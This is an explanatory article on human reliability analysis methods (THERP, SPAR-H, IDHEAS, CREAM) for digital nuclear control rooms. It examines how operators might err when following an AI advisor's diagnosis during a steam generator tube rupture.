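# Human reliability analysis for computerized operator support systems in digital control rooms

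## How human error is estimated for a nuclear control room

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of safety engineering that identifies safety-relevant human failures and estimates their probability. Engineers developed its main methods for nuclear power plants, where the results feed a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model of accident sequences that combines the probabilities of equipment and human failures. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a conference paper from the Halden research project in Norway, repeats the three questions the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses to define risk: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? HRA helps answer these questions for human failures, mainly the second.

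Methods for estimating human error were developed for control rooms with switches and dials. In newer rooms, operators work from screens, and computers sort alarms, display procedures and carry out some of the steps. An operator support system is any computer function that helps operators detect, diagnose, decide or act. It is an AI advisor if a machine-learning model provides the diagnosis or recommendation and the operator makes the decision. It is unclear whether the older methods can account for an AI advisor's advice, which is usually right but sometimes wrong.

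### A steam generator tube rupture

In a pressurized water reactor, water carries heat away from the core at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. It flows through thousands of thin metal tubes inside the steam generators. Separate water outside the tubes, at lower pressure, boils into steam that drives the turbine. When a tube breaks, radioactive coolant flows into the steam side, where the steam lines lead out of the containment building. Azarm and Sancaktar (2018), in *Tools and Methods for Assessing the Risk*, give this bypass of containment as the main reason tube ruptures can contribute significantly to plant risk.

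When a steam generator tube ruptures, the crew sees reactor coolant pressure fall. The water level in the ruptured generator rises although nobody is feeding it more water, and radiation rises in its steam line. Under a US plant's emergency procedure, *E-3 Steam Generator Tube Rupture*, the crew can identify the ruptured generator from any of several cues, including the radiation monitor on each steam line, a reading by an operator in the field, and a radioactive water sample. A broken steam line also affects a single generator, but its level and pressure both fall, according to Samsinn Wikis' *Action class*, an unofficial summary of such procedures.

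Four objectives follow, which Samsinn Wikis' *E-3 — Steam Generator Tube Rupture* lists in order of priority:

1. Identify the ruptured generator and isolate it.
2. Cool the reactor coolant, using the intact generators.
3. Lower the coolant's pressure below that of the ruptured generator, so that the leak stops.
4. Turn off safety injection, the emergency pumps that have been adding water to the reactor, once the plant meets the criteria for doing so.

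The order varies. In ABB CE's *Steam Generator Tube Rupture Recovery*, the guideline for the System 80+ reactor design, operators wait until the coolant leaving the core is below 547°F (286°C) before they isolate the ruptured generator. The US plant's procedure starts isolation earlier, with a setting that keeps the ruptured generator's relief valve shut up to 1,050 pounds per square inch. Under this procedure, a crew that cannot yet tell which generator has ruptured goes on to later steps and comes back when it can. The procedure also cautions the crew to keep at least one generator available for cooling. In a plant with two generators, isolating the wrong one lets the leak continue and removes the healthy cooling path.

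Operators also have limited time. Safety analyses traditionally assumed that they would diagnose the accident and isolate the steam generator within thirty minutes. After a tube ruptured at the Ginna plant in New York State in January 1982, stopping the leak appeared to have taken longer than that.

### The accident as a PRA sequence

A PRA analyst draws the accident as an event tree, which starts with the rupture and forks wherever equipment or the crew can succeed or fail. One fork might be labeled "crew fails to isolate the ruptured generator before it overfills". This is a human failure event, which the analyst defines by its effect on the plant. The event is the same whether nobody noticed the radiation alarm, the crew mistook the accident for a steam-line break, or someone picked the right generator but closed the wrong valve.

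The human error probability (HEP) is the probability of a human failure event in a given context. A crew with a failed radiation monitor has a harder job than one with every instrument working, so the same event has a different HEP in each case.

Some invented round numbers show how the HEP enters the model. Suppose a tube ruptures once in 500 years of reactor operation, or 0.002 times a year. Suppose an isolation valve sticks open on one demand in a thousand, and the crew fails to isolate the generator in time in one accident out of a hundred. Then:

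- rupture and stuck valve: 0.002 × 0.001 = 0.000002 a year
- rupture and crew failure: 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.00002 a year

On these figures, the people contribute ten times as much as the valve. Utilities and regulators care about the HEP because the second line changes in proportion to it. A support system that cut the HEP to a third, or misled crews often enough to triple it, would change the second line by the same factor.

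Leaving the ruptured generator open is an error of omission, while isolating the healthy one is an error of commission, a wrong action that makes the plant less safe. Boring (2014) observes in *Human Reliability Analysis for Digital Human-Machine Interfaces* that PRAs document omissions adequately, but that analysts have had trouble identifying errors of commission. These are harder to identify because there are far more wrong actions an operator could take than required actions to omit.

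### Panels and workstations

An analog control room has a wall of panels. Each pump and valve has its own switch in a fixed place, with meters nearby and rows of alarm tiles above. Operators walk to the switches they need and carry their procedures on paper.

Operators in a digital control room work sitting down. *HRA of digital control rooms*, a 2016 review by Porthin, Liinasuo and Kling for the Finnish research centre VTT, describes a survey by Tian and colleagues of Chinese plants with fully digital instrumentation. The plants had different reactors and suppliers, but they all had workstations, large overview screens, touch screens, computer-based procedures, computer-based alarms and soft controls. A soft control is one that the operator works through software on a screen instead of a physical switch. To close a valve, the operator finds the right display, selects the valve on it, gives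 the command and usually confirms it.

Operators now have to manage the interface as well as run the plant. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory, whose 2002 study Porthin and colleagues summarize, found two ways that managing the interface can interfere with running the plant. Operators may pay attention to the screens instead of the process, or, under high workload, they may call up fewer displays and miss information they need.

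In the same review, Lee and colleagues name six types of slip with soft controls: leaving an operation out, operating the wrong object, performing the wrong operation, confusing one mode of the control with another, operating inadequately, and operating late. Most of these would be familiar to anyone who has used a panel of switches, but Lee and colleagues argue that the causes differ. An operator using soft controls can select the wrong valve on the correct display or be on the wrong display altogether.

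An older problem is the flood of alarms that a serious upset sets off. As Bye describes, operators often judge roughly what state the plant is in from the pattern of those alarms. Software can now filter the flood, which helps as long as the remaining alarms still form a recognizable pattern.

Support can reach every phase of the operators' work, in Bye's account, from detection through diagnosis and planning to action. Sorted by the mental task it assists, and applied to the tube rupture, it looks like this:

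| Mental task | Kinds of support | In a tube rupture |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Alarm filtering, overview displays, anomaly detection | Puts the steam-line radiation alarm at the top of the list |
| Understanding | Diagnosis systems, trend displays | Names the accident and the generator |
| Deciding | Computer-based procedures, recommended responses | Opens the tube-rupture procedure and shows which conditions the plant meets |
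| Acting | Soft controls, automated procedure steps | Closes the isolation valves in order once the operator approves |

Errors in some rows are riskier than errors in others. An error in the second row can affect the third and fourth, because a crew that misidentifies the accident will then follow the wrong procedure, perhaps without further error.

### From lookup tables to IDHEAS

The oldest method still in wide use is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann. An analyst splits the operators' task into small steps, such as reading a meter or turning a switch, and looks up the nominal human error probability (HEP) for the closest match to each step in a set of tables. The analyst adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress and for the way one failure makes the next more likely, then combines them.

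SPAR-H, which the NRC published in 2005, does away with the long list of tasks. It starts from 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action, and multiplies the starting value by ratings for eight features of the context. Such features are performance-influencing factors (PIFs); SPAR-H and other older methods say performance-shaping factors. High stress doubles the HEP, and so does moderate complexity, so a crew that diagnoses a moderately complex accident under high stress gets

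0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04.

A poor interface multiplies by a further 10. The plain product would be 0.4, but with three factors against the crew SPAR-H applies a correction that keeps the result below 1. With N for the starting value and C for the product of the multipliers,

HEP = N × C / (N × (C − 1) + 1) = 0.01 × 40 / (0.01 × 39 + 1) ≈ 0.29.

A good interface only halves the human error probability (HEP), and an analyst who wants to give credit for a whole digital control room has to do so mainly through this one factor. Boring points out that SPAR-H derives its starting HEPs from THERP, the older method.

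A second generation of methods starts from cognition and context. In CREAM, which Erik Hollnagel published in 1998, the analyst rates nine common performance conditions and uses the ratings to infer how orderly the crew's control of the situation is. In ATHEANA, an NRC method from 2000, the analyst searches for error-forcing contexts, the combinations of plant conditions and PIFs that make an unsafe action likely. In the NRC's more recent IDHEAS family, the analyst divides an action into macrocognitive functions, which are broad mental tasks such as detection and understanding, and estimates the probability that each will fail.

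Analysts follow similar steps whatever the method. They start with a human failure event from the PRA. The analyst reads the procedure for it, works out how much time the crew has and how much it needs, talks to operators and trainers, and if possible watches crews attempt the scenario in a simulator. The analyst then judges which steps are critical, how each could go wrong, who might notice the error and correct it, and which PIFs are bad enough to count. After using the method to convert those judgments into an HEP, the analyst checks whether an earlier failure in the same sequence would make this one more likely, then returns the HEP to the PRA.

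The middle of that process leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Julius and colleagues (cited by Porthin and colleagues) noted that HRA methods could still produce significantly different results after forty years of plant operation and nearly thirty of analysis.

### Why analysts doubted the old numbers

In 2014 Boring reviewed the methods commonly used in the US nuclear industry, including THERP, SPAR-H and ATHEANA, and concluded that none had been designed for digital interfaces and that there was no guidance for applying them to such interfaces. Boring was proposing research to fill this gap and so had some reason to overstate it, but the example from THERP is hard to dispute. THERP's table of errors in check-reading a display (glancing at it to see whether a value is within limits) has seven entries for analog meters and one for digital indicators, of the sort that existed in 1983.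 An analyst can apply that one entry to a modern screen, but doing so "clearly oversteps" what the method was for.

An analyst also can't assume that computers lower every estimate of error. Boring explains that operators are less likely to skip a step in a computerized procedure, since the software may check that they have completed it. But software can crash, unlike paper, and operators may become less vigilant while automation runs the steps for them. Because these gains and losses involve different failures, a single multiplier can't account for both.

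ATHEANA had the opposite problem from THERP. Boring judged it flexible enough for a digital control room, but it offered so little guidance that each analysis would be almost the first of its kind and would need an expert in digital interfaces.

Boring's most useful distinction is between the PIFs that should remain valid when the technology changes and those that won't. Workload, stress and experience are internal to the operator. High workload affects a person's thinking in much the same way whether meters or screens caused it. The interface and the procedures are external, and what makes them good depends on the technology, so their multipliers need fresh data. Boring cites a consistent finding from the petroleum industry, where Rasmussen and Laumann examined SPAR-H for computerized control rooms and found that its interface factor needed new assumptions and weights. One vendor of small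 reactors told Boring that every risk-significant human failure event it had found so far involved a digital interface. Lacking a suitable method, the vendor had used deliberately pessimistic screening values.

### The same accident with an AI advisor

Suppose the crew in the tube rupture scenario also has an AI advisor. The reactor has shut down, dozens of alarms are coming in, and one screen shows "steam generator tube rupture, generator B" with a confidence of 0.91. The crew still has its instruments and its procedure, and it still makes the decision.

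If the advisor is right, it may save several minutes. But it could also wrongly diagnose a steam-line break, identify the right accident in the wrong generator, or give the right answer with a confidence of 0.55, too low to convince the crew. Even if the confidence values are well calibrated, about nine of every hundred diagnoses shown at 0.91 will be wrong, and the screen doesn't show which ones. A crew with automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough independent checking, might follow the advisor and isolate generator A even though the radiation monitor on generator B's steam line is reading high.

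Bye calls it miscalibrated trust when a user trusts a system that gives wrong answers or distrusts one that is always right. Bye nevertheless doubts that AI support brings new human failure modes compared with ordinary automation. Bye suggests that the human's role in relation to the technology is what matters, and that most modern HRA methods should still work because they start from the human. Bye offers this as a "maybe" and gives no data for it. The assumption is reasonable for failures such as misreading a display. It is less certain for a crew that has seen the advisor be right two hundred times in a row, because the context then includes a track record, which few dials have had.

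### AI in nuclear plants in late 2026

No such advisor appears to be in use in a US control room yet, although AI is now common in US plants. Bye makes a useful distinction between systems inside and outside the control loop, which consists of the operators and the other functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time. Alarm filters, diagnosis systems and procedure systems are inside the loop. Maintenance planning and searches through old event reports are outside it, and their users are mostly engineers with time to check an answer. The distinction is imperfect, since a bad maintenance decision can leave a hidden fault that a crew encounters months later.

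Nearly all AI deployment at nuclear plants so far is outside the control room. In November 2024, the California company Atomic Canyon announced the installation of a generative AI system at the Diablo Canyon plant, first used for regulatory compliance, according to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025). In August 2026, the company launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) for the whole US fleet. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes its first two tools. One answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides and technical reports, and the other searches past operating experience by meaning instead of keyword. Plants, including those of Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, had piloted the tools for six months. The underlying models were trained on public NRC documents,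 and NIVA adds the industry's own operating records and corrective procedures for equipment, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*.

Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October *IEEE Spectrum* report that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools during the year and most had accepted. The report also says that NIVA and the products of a competitor, Nuclearn, "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

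A third NIVA tool may test that. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), an Electric Power Research Institute presentation, describes AI-assisted troubleshooting plans for degraded components or system conditions. The March schedule had the module arriving in the second quarter of 2026, but in August it was still in development, with a pilot planned for later in the year. An engineer who uses such a plan to prepare next week's repair is outside the control loop. If a shift crew consults it during an upset, Bye would hold it to the standards for an advisory system in the control room, even though the software might be identical.

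AI support for control room operators is still at the research and training stage. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes how Argonne National Laboratory engineers combined their diagnostic tool, PRO-AID, with generative AI to give operators diagnoses in clear language. In April 2025 Slashdot relayed a report that the tool had not yet reached a commercial plant. AI may reach operator training sooner. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reported in October 2026 that Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions were building AI into plant simulators. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, from September 2025, describes gaps to close before AI can move from research to operational use.

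Regulators have started to practise on mock safety cases. In a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, they worked with plant operators and technologists through a case for an AI system that detects anomalies in live plant data. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the participants saw real value in the system, but that technical justification remained a challenge. For high-stakes uses, they judged that explainable output was not enough by itself and wanted other barriers as well, such as a physics model to corroborate the AI. Bye notes that AI engineers may be pleased with correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. An AI advisor does not have to reach that rate alone if a crew checks its advice, but the crew's checking then has to make up the difference,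 and someone has to estimate how often it will succeed.

US rules leave room for such systems. The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and in October 2024 it found them generally sufficient for AI. It also found areas where guidance may need work, including training and human factors engineering, according to NEI Magazine. The NRC's web pages now call AI "super intelligence", or SI, a term its staff adopted from an executive order.

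## The IDHEAS failure modes applied to operators reading machine advice

An analyst has to classify the failure before estimating how often a crew would follow bad advice. The IDHEAS methods classify failures by which mental task went wrong. A crew that isolates the wrong generator on a machine's advice could have failed at any of several mental tasks.

### Three reports from the NRC

IDHEAS began as a literature review. A team that included Boring went through thousands of papers and technical reports for the NRC's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (NUREG-2114, 2016), looking first for findings about experienced crews who work from procedures. The team sorted the findings under five macrocognitive functions: detecting and noticing, understanding and sensemaking, decisionmaking, action, and teamwork.

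*The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (NRC, NUREG-2198, 2021) extends this work to severe conditions and to teams in different places. It also narrows the fifth function from teamwork in general to coordination between teams. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (NRC, NUREG-2256, 2022) is the version for analyzing particular events and comes with a worksheet and software.

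IDHEAS-ECA defines five cognitive failure modes (CFMs), each of which is the failure of one macrocognitive function that a task requires. Each function consists of smaller steps, which the NRC calls processors, and fails when one or more of them go wrong.

| Function | What it covers | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Noticing cues or gathering information | D1 form a mental model of what to look for; D2 choose and attend to sources; D3 perceive and classify; D4 verify; D5 record or pass on |
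| Understanding | Combining information with a mental model to make sense of the situation | U1 assess and select data; U2 select, adapt or develop the mental model; U3 integrate the two; U4 verify and revise; U5 pass on |
| Decisionmaking | Choosing strategies, planning, weighing options, making judgments | DM1 settle how to decide; DM2 manage goals and criteria; DM3 acquire and select data; DM4 decide; DM5 simulate or evaluate the decision; DM6 communicate and authorize |
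| Action execution | Carrying out the decision on a physical component or system | E1 assess the plan; E2 develop or modify the steps; E3 prepare and coordinate; E4 carry out; E5 verify and adjust |
| Interteam coordination | How separate teams work together | T1 set up the arrangements; T2 manage information; T3 keep a shared picture; T4 manage resources; T5 plan joint work; T6 carry out commands; T7 verify and control |

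Observers can see few of the processors directly, so the NRC also lists detailed failure modes that they might see, such as nobody perceiving a key alarm.

The five labels alone are too coarse for machine advice, because an operator can perform a function and still skip one of its processors. John Stetkar, a risk consultant, made a more general version of this point about a draft of the general methodology, in which NRC staff told readers with no interest in the science that they could skip the chapters on cognition. In *Comments on Draft NUREG-2198*, Stetkar (2020) strongly disagreed, arguing that analysts need to understand the method's cognitive basis. In the published version, the staff call those chapters essential.

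### Two rules for choosing a failure mode

The first rule is that, in the NRC's words, "CFM2 through CFM5 are conditional, assuming that the preceding macrocognitive functions are successful." A failure of understanding therefore means that the crew detected the cues correctly but misjudged the situation. A failure of decisionmaking means that the crew detected the cues and understood the situation correctly but chose badly. A failure of action execution means that the crew also made the right decision but did not carry it out correctly. The rule keeps the analyst from counting one error twice when combining the probabilities of the five modes.

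The second rule limits the fifth mode, which is "exclusively for failure of interteam coordination, communication, and cooperation". The operators and supervisor in a control room are one team. If one of them mishears another or fails to check a colleague's reading, the failure is classified under whichever of the other four functions they were performing. Operators in the plant generally count as a separate team because they may have their own objectives.

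The NRC also tells analysts to choose failure modes by the nature of the task, regardless of the conditions. Failure of understanding applies only if the task requires people to integrate information. The better reading is that it still applies when an AI advisor displays a diagnosis, because the crew still makes the decision and can't check the diagnosis without putting the evidence together itself. An analyst could instead reason that the crew only has to read the diagnosis on the screen. That would remove failure of understanding from the analysis and lower the HEP, even though the crew's own diagnosis may be the only check on the advisor's.

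NRC staff acknowledge in IDHEAS-ECA that the line between detection and understanding can be ambiguous, as can the line between understanding and decisionmaking, although in the general methodology they describe the five failure modes as non-overlapping in theory. For example, reading several instruments is detection, but going back for more readings because the first ones don't make sense is part of understanding.

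### The tube-rupture crew and a wrong answer

Suppose a tube has ruptured in generator B, but the advisor identifies generator A with a confidence of 0.91. The human failure event is the crew's failure to isolate B in time.

The NRC recommends starting with the whole action as a single critical task, one whose failure makes the action fail, and splitting it only where the context differs. The context differs here because the advisor helps the crew identify the ruptured generator but doesn't close any valves. A reasonable analysis would have two critical tasks, identifying the generator and isolating it.

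**Detection.** The NRC describes detection as an active search in which the operator starts with an idea of what to look for (D1), and that idea guides the rest of the search. The advisor supplies such an idea, so an operator who has just read "generator A" may check A's instruments and never check the radiation monitor on B's steam line (D2). The operator may also treat the advisor's message as an instrument reading and not verify it (D4). The NRC's detailed failure modes for D4 include failing to check one's own reading and failing to have a colleague check it.

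The NRC uses a tube rupture to explain the understanding function. No single indication confirms the rupture, so operators have to combine radiation readings with water levels. When the plant is at power, even the levels may not help, because the control system holds them steady. Operators would then look for a mismatch between feedwater flow and steam flow, or for a rise in charging flow, the water that pumps add to the reactor coolant.

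An advisor combines the data itself and may show only the result. A crew that starts from the result can select the data that fit it (U1) and stop before accounting for the rest (U4). U4 includes the detailed failure mode "premature termination of data collection". In this version of the accident, the operator does see the high reading on B, decides the monitor must be faulty, and moves on.

**Decisionmaking.** A failure lies in decisionmaking alone only if the diagnosis is right. Suppose the advisor correctly identifies B, and the crew checks and agrees. The advisor then recommends turning off safety injection before the plant meets the criteria, and the supervisor approves without working out what would happen next (DM5). DM1 is rarely the problem because procedures specify who decides what in a control room. In normal and emergency operation, the shift supervisor performs the other five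 processors with help from the rest of the crew.

The NRC lists several biases that can impair these steps. Anchoring is a preference for the first option a person sees, which could easily be the advisor's. Overconfidence can follow when an action has worked before. The NRC is describing trust in an action, not in a source of advice, but a crew whose advisor has been right two hundred times in a row could become overconfident in a similar way.

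People can also misuse good information, as when a supervisor treats a well-calibrated probability of 0.91 as certainty. The 2019 draft of the general methodology had a detailed failure mode for this, "misinterpretation or misuse of selected information", which the NRC staff deleted in 2020. Stetkar asked what other mode would cover decisionmakers who have enough of the right information but don't use it correctly. The staff restored the mode in the published version, which helps analysts assess displays that show probabilities.

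**Action execution.** A crew that mistakenly believes A has ruptured and closes A's valves has carried out its plan as intended, so this error of commission isn't a failure of action execution. It would be one if the crew had meant to close B's valves and closed A's instead. The advisor could still contribute to an execution failure through E5, if the operator relied on its display to confirm that the isolation had worked and didn't check the plant's response.

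The interteam coordination failure mode usually doesn't apply to a tube rupture, because the response typically needs no coordination between teams. *From Checklists to Chatbots* (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025) reports this comment from Jing Xing and James Chang, two of the developers of IDHEAS-ECA, who reviewed an analysis of the accident written with that method by the language model Claude Opus 4.1. They also corrected the model's name for the fifth function from "teamwork" to "interteam coordination" and pointed out that D1 to D5 are processors, whereas the model had presented D1 as a failure mode.

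A crew that asks a field operator for a radiation reading is an exception, because the request crosses from one team to another. But if the advisor's answer looks so certain that nobody asks for the reading, the failure is in understanding, because the crew stopped collecting data too soon.

### Digital equipment as a test of the method

The NRC staff consider IDHEAS technology-neutral. Xing and Chang (2023) explain in *Application of Human Reliability Analysis to DI&C Control Room Modernization* that the five failure modes come from what people do mentally, which stays the same when the equipment changes. The equipment does affect which cognitive processors are likely to fail, and Xing and Chang expect digital features to bring detailed failure modes that analog equipment would not.

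They tested this on a list of digital design features compiled by Presley and colleagues. For each feature, they asked what task it serves, matched the task to a macrocognitive function, and went through that function's processors looking for likely errors. An alarm system, for example, serves the task of receiving and responding to alarms, which is detection. The results for alarms include these:

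| Digital feature | Likely errors |
|---|---|
| How prominently alarms appear, for example in a scrolling list | Not attending to the source (D2); putting an alarm in the wrong category or responding to it wrongly (D3) |
| Complex alarms with automatic priorities | Giving alarms the wrong priority (D1) |

The exercise shows that an analyst can describe errors with digital equipment in IDHEAS terms. This is fairly easy, because almost any error would fit under five headings this broad. Xing and Chang present the mapping as preliminary. They used generic tasks instead of analyzing those of a real digital system, and as developers of the method they were not neutral judges of it.

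They also worked through two cases adapted from real events. Both concern people maintaining or operating the digital equipment itself, not operators controlling a reactor. In both, someone performed a simple action that would have been very reliable with knobs and dials. Soft controls take away the sight and feel of the action and make it harder or impossible for colleagues to check. The equipment also acts so quickly that people have less chance to notice an error before it has consequences. These cases are useful evidence about action execution, but they have little bearing on diagnosis, where an AI advisor would do most of its good or harm.

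The first step of the same procedure would be hard to apply to an advisor, because the advisor's task isn't obvious. If its panel serves to alert the crew, the analyst should examine detection. If it serves to diagnose the plant, the function is understanding, which involves a different set of errors.

### Hildebrandt's four AI failures

On a web page titled *IDHEAS-ECA*, Michael Hildebrandt of the Institute for Energy Technology in Halden proposes extending the method to AI advice. He adds four failure modes and assigns each to a function, but gives no data on how often any of them occurs. The last column below compares his assignments with the NRC's definitions.

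| Proposed failure | What happens | Hildebrandt's function | Under the NRC's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert fatigue | After many low-value messages, the operator ignores the advisor and misses a real alert | Detection | Detection |
| Mode confusion | The operator misunderstands the advisor's operating mode, context or confidence | Understanding | Usually understanding |
| Automation bias | The operator follows a wrong recommendation without evaluating it independently | Decisionmaking | Depends on what the operator accepts |
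| Reconciliation failure | The operator doesn't resolve a disagreement between the advisor and their own assessment | Teamwork | Understanding, in most cases |

Alert fatigue fits the IDHEAS failure modes well, because an operator who no longer looks at the advisor's panel is failing to attend to a source of information (D2). Mode confusion mostly fits too. An operator who thinks the advisor is reading live data when it is replaying data from an hour ago has the wrong mental model (U2). Misreading 0.55 as 0.95 would instead be a failure of detection.

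Reconciliation failure belongs under understanding, where the NRC lists resolving conflicts in information as an activity and "conflicts in data not resolved" as an example of a detailed failure. The fifth mode can't apply under the NRC's second rule, because one operator and one screen are not two teams. Hildebrandt's page calls the fifth function "teamwork", its name in 2016, and describes it as covering interaction between crew members, which leads to the suggestion that analysts model the advisor as a team member. Even if they did, the advisor would be a member of the same team, and its disagreements with the operators would still fall under the other four functions.

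Automation bias is harder to classify. If the crew wrongly accepts "the rupture is in generator A", everything it does afterwards follows from a false understanding of the plant. Isolating A would be correct if A had ruptured. Because failure of decisionmaking assumes a correct understanding, the NRC's first rule excludes it, and the error is a failure of understanding.

Hildebrandt's choice has some merit. The NRC's definition of decisionmaking includes making judgments on qualitative information, and accepting advice is surely a judgment. The NRC also lists anchoring, confirmation bias and overconfidence under decisionmaking, while its list for understanding has no heading for biases. In the general methodology, NRC staff illustrate how much deciding operators do while following procedures with the example of deciding what an uncontrolled rise in a steam generator's water level means, which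 most people would call a diagnosis.

But the biases are listed as mechanisms, the underlying reasons a processor fails, and the NRC notes that different processors can share a mechanism. The list for understanding also includes keeping a mental model that should be rejected, which is a fair description of confirmation bias. The conditional rule, by contrast, is an explicit instruction in the version of the method that analysts use, so it should take precedence over an example in the general methodology.

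"Automation bias" is also an awkward name for a failure mode, since it refers to a tendency. Hildebrandt praises IDHEAS-ECA for separating what goes wrong from the conditions that make it more likely, and treats the reliability of the AI as one of those conditions, a PIF. The bias itself sits somewhere between the two. The failure is whatever the operator left out because of it, and that could be any of these:

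- The operator never looked at generator B's radiation monitor. This is a failure of detection.
- The operator saw the high reading and explained it away. This is a failure of understanding.
- The operator knew that B had ruptured and accepted an unsuitable response to it. This is a failure of decisionmaking.

The first two cases end with the same valve closed on the same healthy generator. A simulator study could distinguish them using eye tracking or a follow-up interview, but not from a log of valve positions alone. An analyst who classifies every case as a decisionmaking failure would examine how the supervisor weighed the options and could miss that nobody had looked at the monitor.

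### When the diagnosis arrives before the cues

The NRC's timeline for a human action starts with a cue, followed by detection, understanding, decisionmaking and the action itself. If the advisory system is fast, the crew may read its diagnosis before reading the instruments, and then look for cues with that diagnosis already in mind.

This is less of a problem for the method than it first seems, because the NRC never claims that people think in a fixed order. Detection starts from a mental model, so operators always have an expectation before the reading, and U4 consists of repeating the earlier steps. Experienced operators also have hunches and check them. Analysts use the conditional rule to assign failures to categories, and they can apply it whatever order the operator's thoughts came in.

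A more serious problem is deciding what counts as a cue. The NRC's definition is broad enough to include an alarm, an indication, a procedure instruction or a report from the site, so an advisor's message seems to qualify. But the message gives a diagnosis, which is the product of understanding. If the analyst counts the message as the cue, a crew that accurately reads "generator A" has succeeded at detection even if it has looked at no instruments.

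Stetkar raised a related doubt about the detailed failure modes for detection, where the NRC lists missed alarms separately from other missed cues. He saw no need for the distinction and argued that whether people perceive information correctly should depend on its overall quality and availability. The NRC staff kept the distinction. An advisor's message doesn't fit neatly into either category, since it may flash and sound like an alarm while reporting a conclusion drawn from a dozen other cues.

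In Hildebrandt and Arigi's study, the language model gave the crew credit for signs of the tube rupture that appeared before the reactor shut down. The reviewers replied that a PRA typically credits only the cues that the procedures explicitly identify. Applying that principle to machine advice would mean that the cues for a tube rupture remain the radiation monitors and the other indications in the procedure, and the advisor's message is additional information. A crew that read only the message would have failed at detection. This would change if a plant wrote the advisor into its procedures, which is a good reason to think carefully before doing so.

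The last difficulty is with the estimates. Suppose a hundred crews receive the wrong diagnosis (the numbers here are invented). Twenty never look at generator B's monitor. Of the other eighty, twenty see the high reading and explain it away. In total, forty crews isolate the wrong generator. The probability of a failure of understanding, given successful detection, is 20 out of 80, or 25%.

The arithmetic is sound regardless of the order in which the crews reasoned. But an analyst can't take the 25% from crews that worked without an advisor, because one wrong message affects both where operators look and how they interpret what they see. Taking it from crews that an instructor had told to look at the monitor wouldn't be safe either, because the eighty crews in the example looked at it despite the advice and were probably more sceptical than the twenty that didn't.

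## CREAM performance conditions and control modes

An IDHEAS analyst starts with the mental task that failed, whereas an analyst using CREAM, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method, can make a first estimate of the HEP from working conditions alone. An AI advisor would be one of those conditions, and CREAM already rates the interface and the support it gives operators.

Hollnagel's method has two versions. The basic version is for screening and gives a range of probabilities. The extended version gives an HEP for a particular kind of error.

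### Nine ratings and a count

In the basic version, the analyst rates nine common performance conditions (CPCs), which do much the same job as PIFs. Bedford and Bayley (2008), in *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability*, an unpublished working paper, list the levels and their expected effects:

| Condition | Improves reliability | No significant effect | Reduces reliability |
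|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Very efficient | Efficient | Inefficient; deficient |
| Working conditions | Advantageous | Compatible | Incompatible |
| Interface and operational support | Supportive | Adequate; tolerable | Inappropriate |
| Procedures and plans | Appropriate | Acceptable | Inappropriate |
| Simultaneous goals | (none) | Fewer than capacity; matching capacity | More than capacity |
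| Available time | Adequate | Temporarily inadequate | Continuously inadequate |
| Time of day | (none) | Day | Night |
| Training and expertise | Adequate, high experience | Adequate, limited experience | Inadequate |
| Crew collaboration | Very efficient | Efficient; inefficient | Deficient |

The analyst counts the conditions that improve reliability and those that reduce it, then looks up the two totals on a chart with four regions. Each region represents a control mode with its own range of failure probabilities.

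| Control mode | How people choose the next action | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | They have time to consider wider goals | 0.000005 to 0.01 |
| Tactical | They follow a known procedure, with some improvisation | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Opportunistic | They go by habit or the most obvious feature of the situation | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Scrambled | Their choice is haphazard | 0.1 to 1 |

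The borders between control modes on the chart run roughly diagonally, so D, the number of improving conditions minus the number of reducing ones, is a good guide to the mode. Control is approximately strategic when D is 4 or more, tactical from 3 down to −1, opportunistic from −2 to −5, and scrambled below −5.

Before counting, the analyst adjusts some ratings because the conditions affect one another. For example, Fauchille and Roisin (2016) point out in *A French Experiment about CREAM* that having too many goals makes working conditions worse. The adjustment rule can raise the rating for number of goals to "improved", a level that this condition doesn't have, so Bedford and Bayley left it at "not significant".

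They then worked through all 31,104 combinations of levels. About 52% gave tactical control, 37% opportunistic, 7% scrambled and 4% strategic. Real control rooms won't be spread evenly over the combinations, but strategic control requires many good ratings.

### The tube rupture with and without an advisor

*International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which crews handled tube ruptures in the Halden simulator while teams of analysts tried to predict the results with various methods. The CREAM team judged that procedures and training improved the crews' reliability in cooling the reactor and that nothing reduced it.

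The first column below applies those ratings to identifying and isolating the ruptured generator. The other columns are illustrative. Organisation, working conditions and time of day are neutral in every column, and the example assumes that the adjustment has no effect.

| Condition | No advisor | Right advice | Wrong advice, accepted | Wrong advice, doubted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface and support | Adequate (0) | Supportive (+) | Inappropriate (−) | Inappropriate (−) |
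| Procedures | Appropriate (+) | Appropriate (+) | Appropriate (+) | Acceptable (0) |
| Simultaneous goals | Matching capacity (0) | Fewer than capacity (0) | Fewer than capacity (0) | More than capacity (−) |
| Available time | Temporarily inadequate (0) | Adequate (+) | Adequate (+) | Continuously inadequate (−) |
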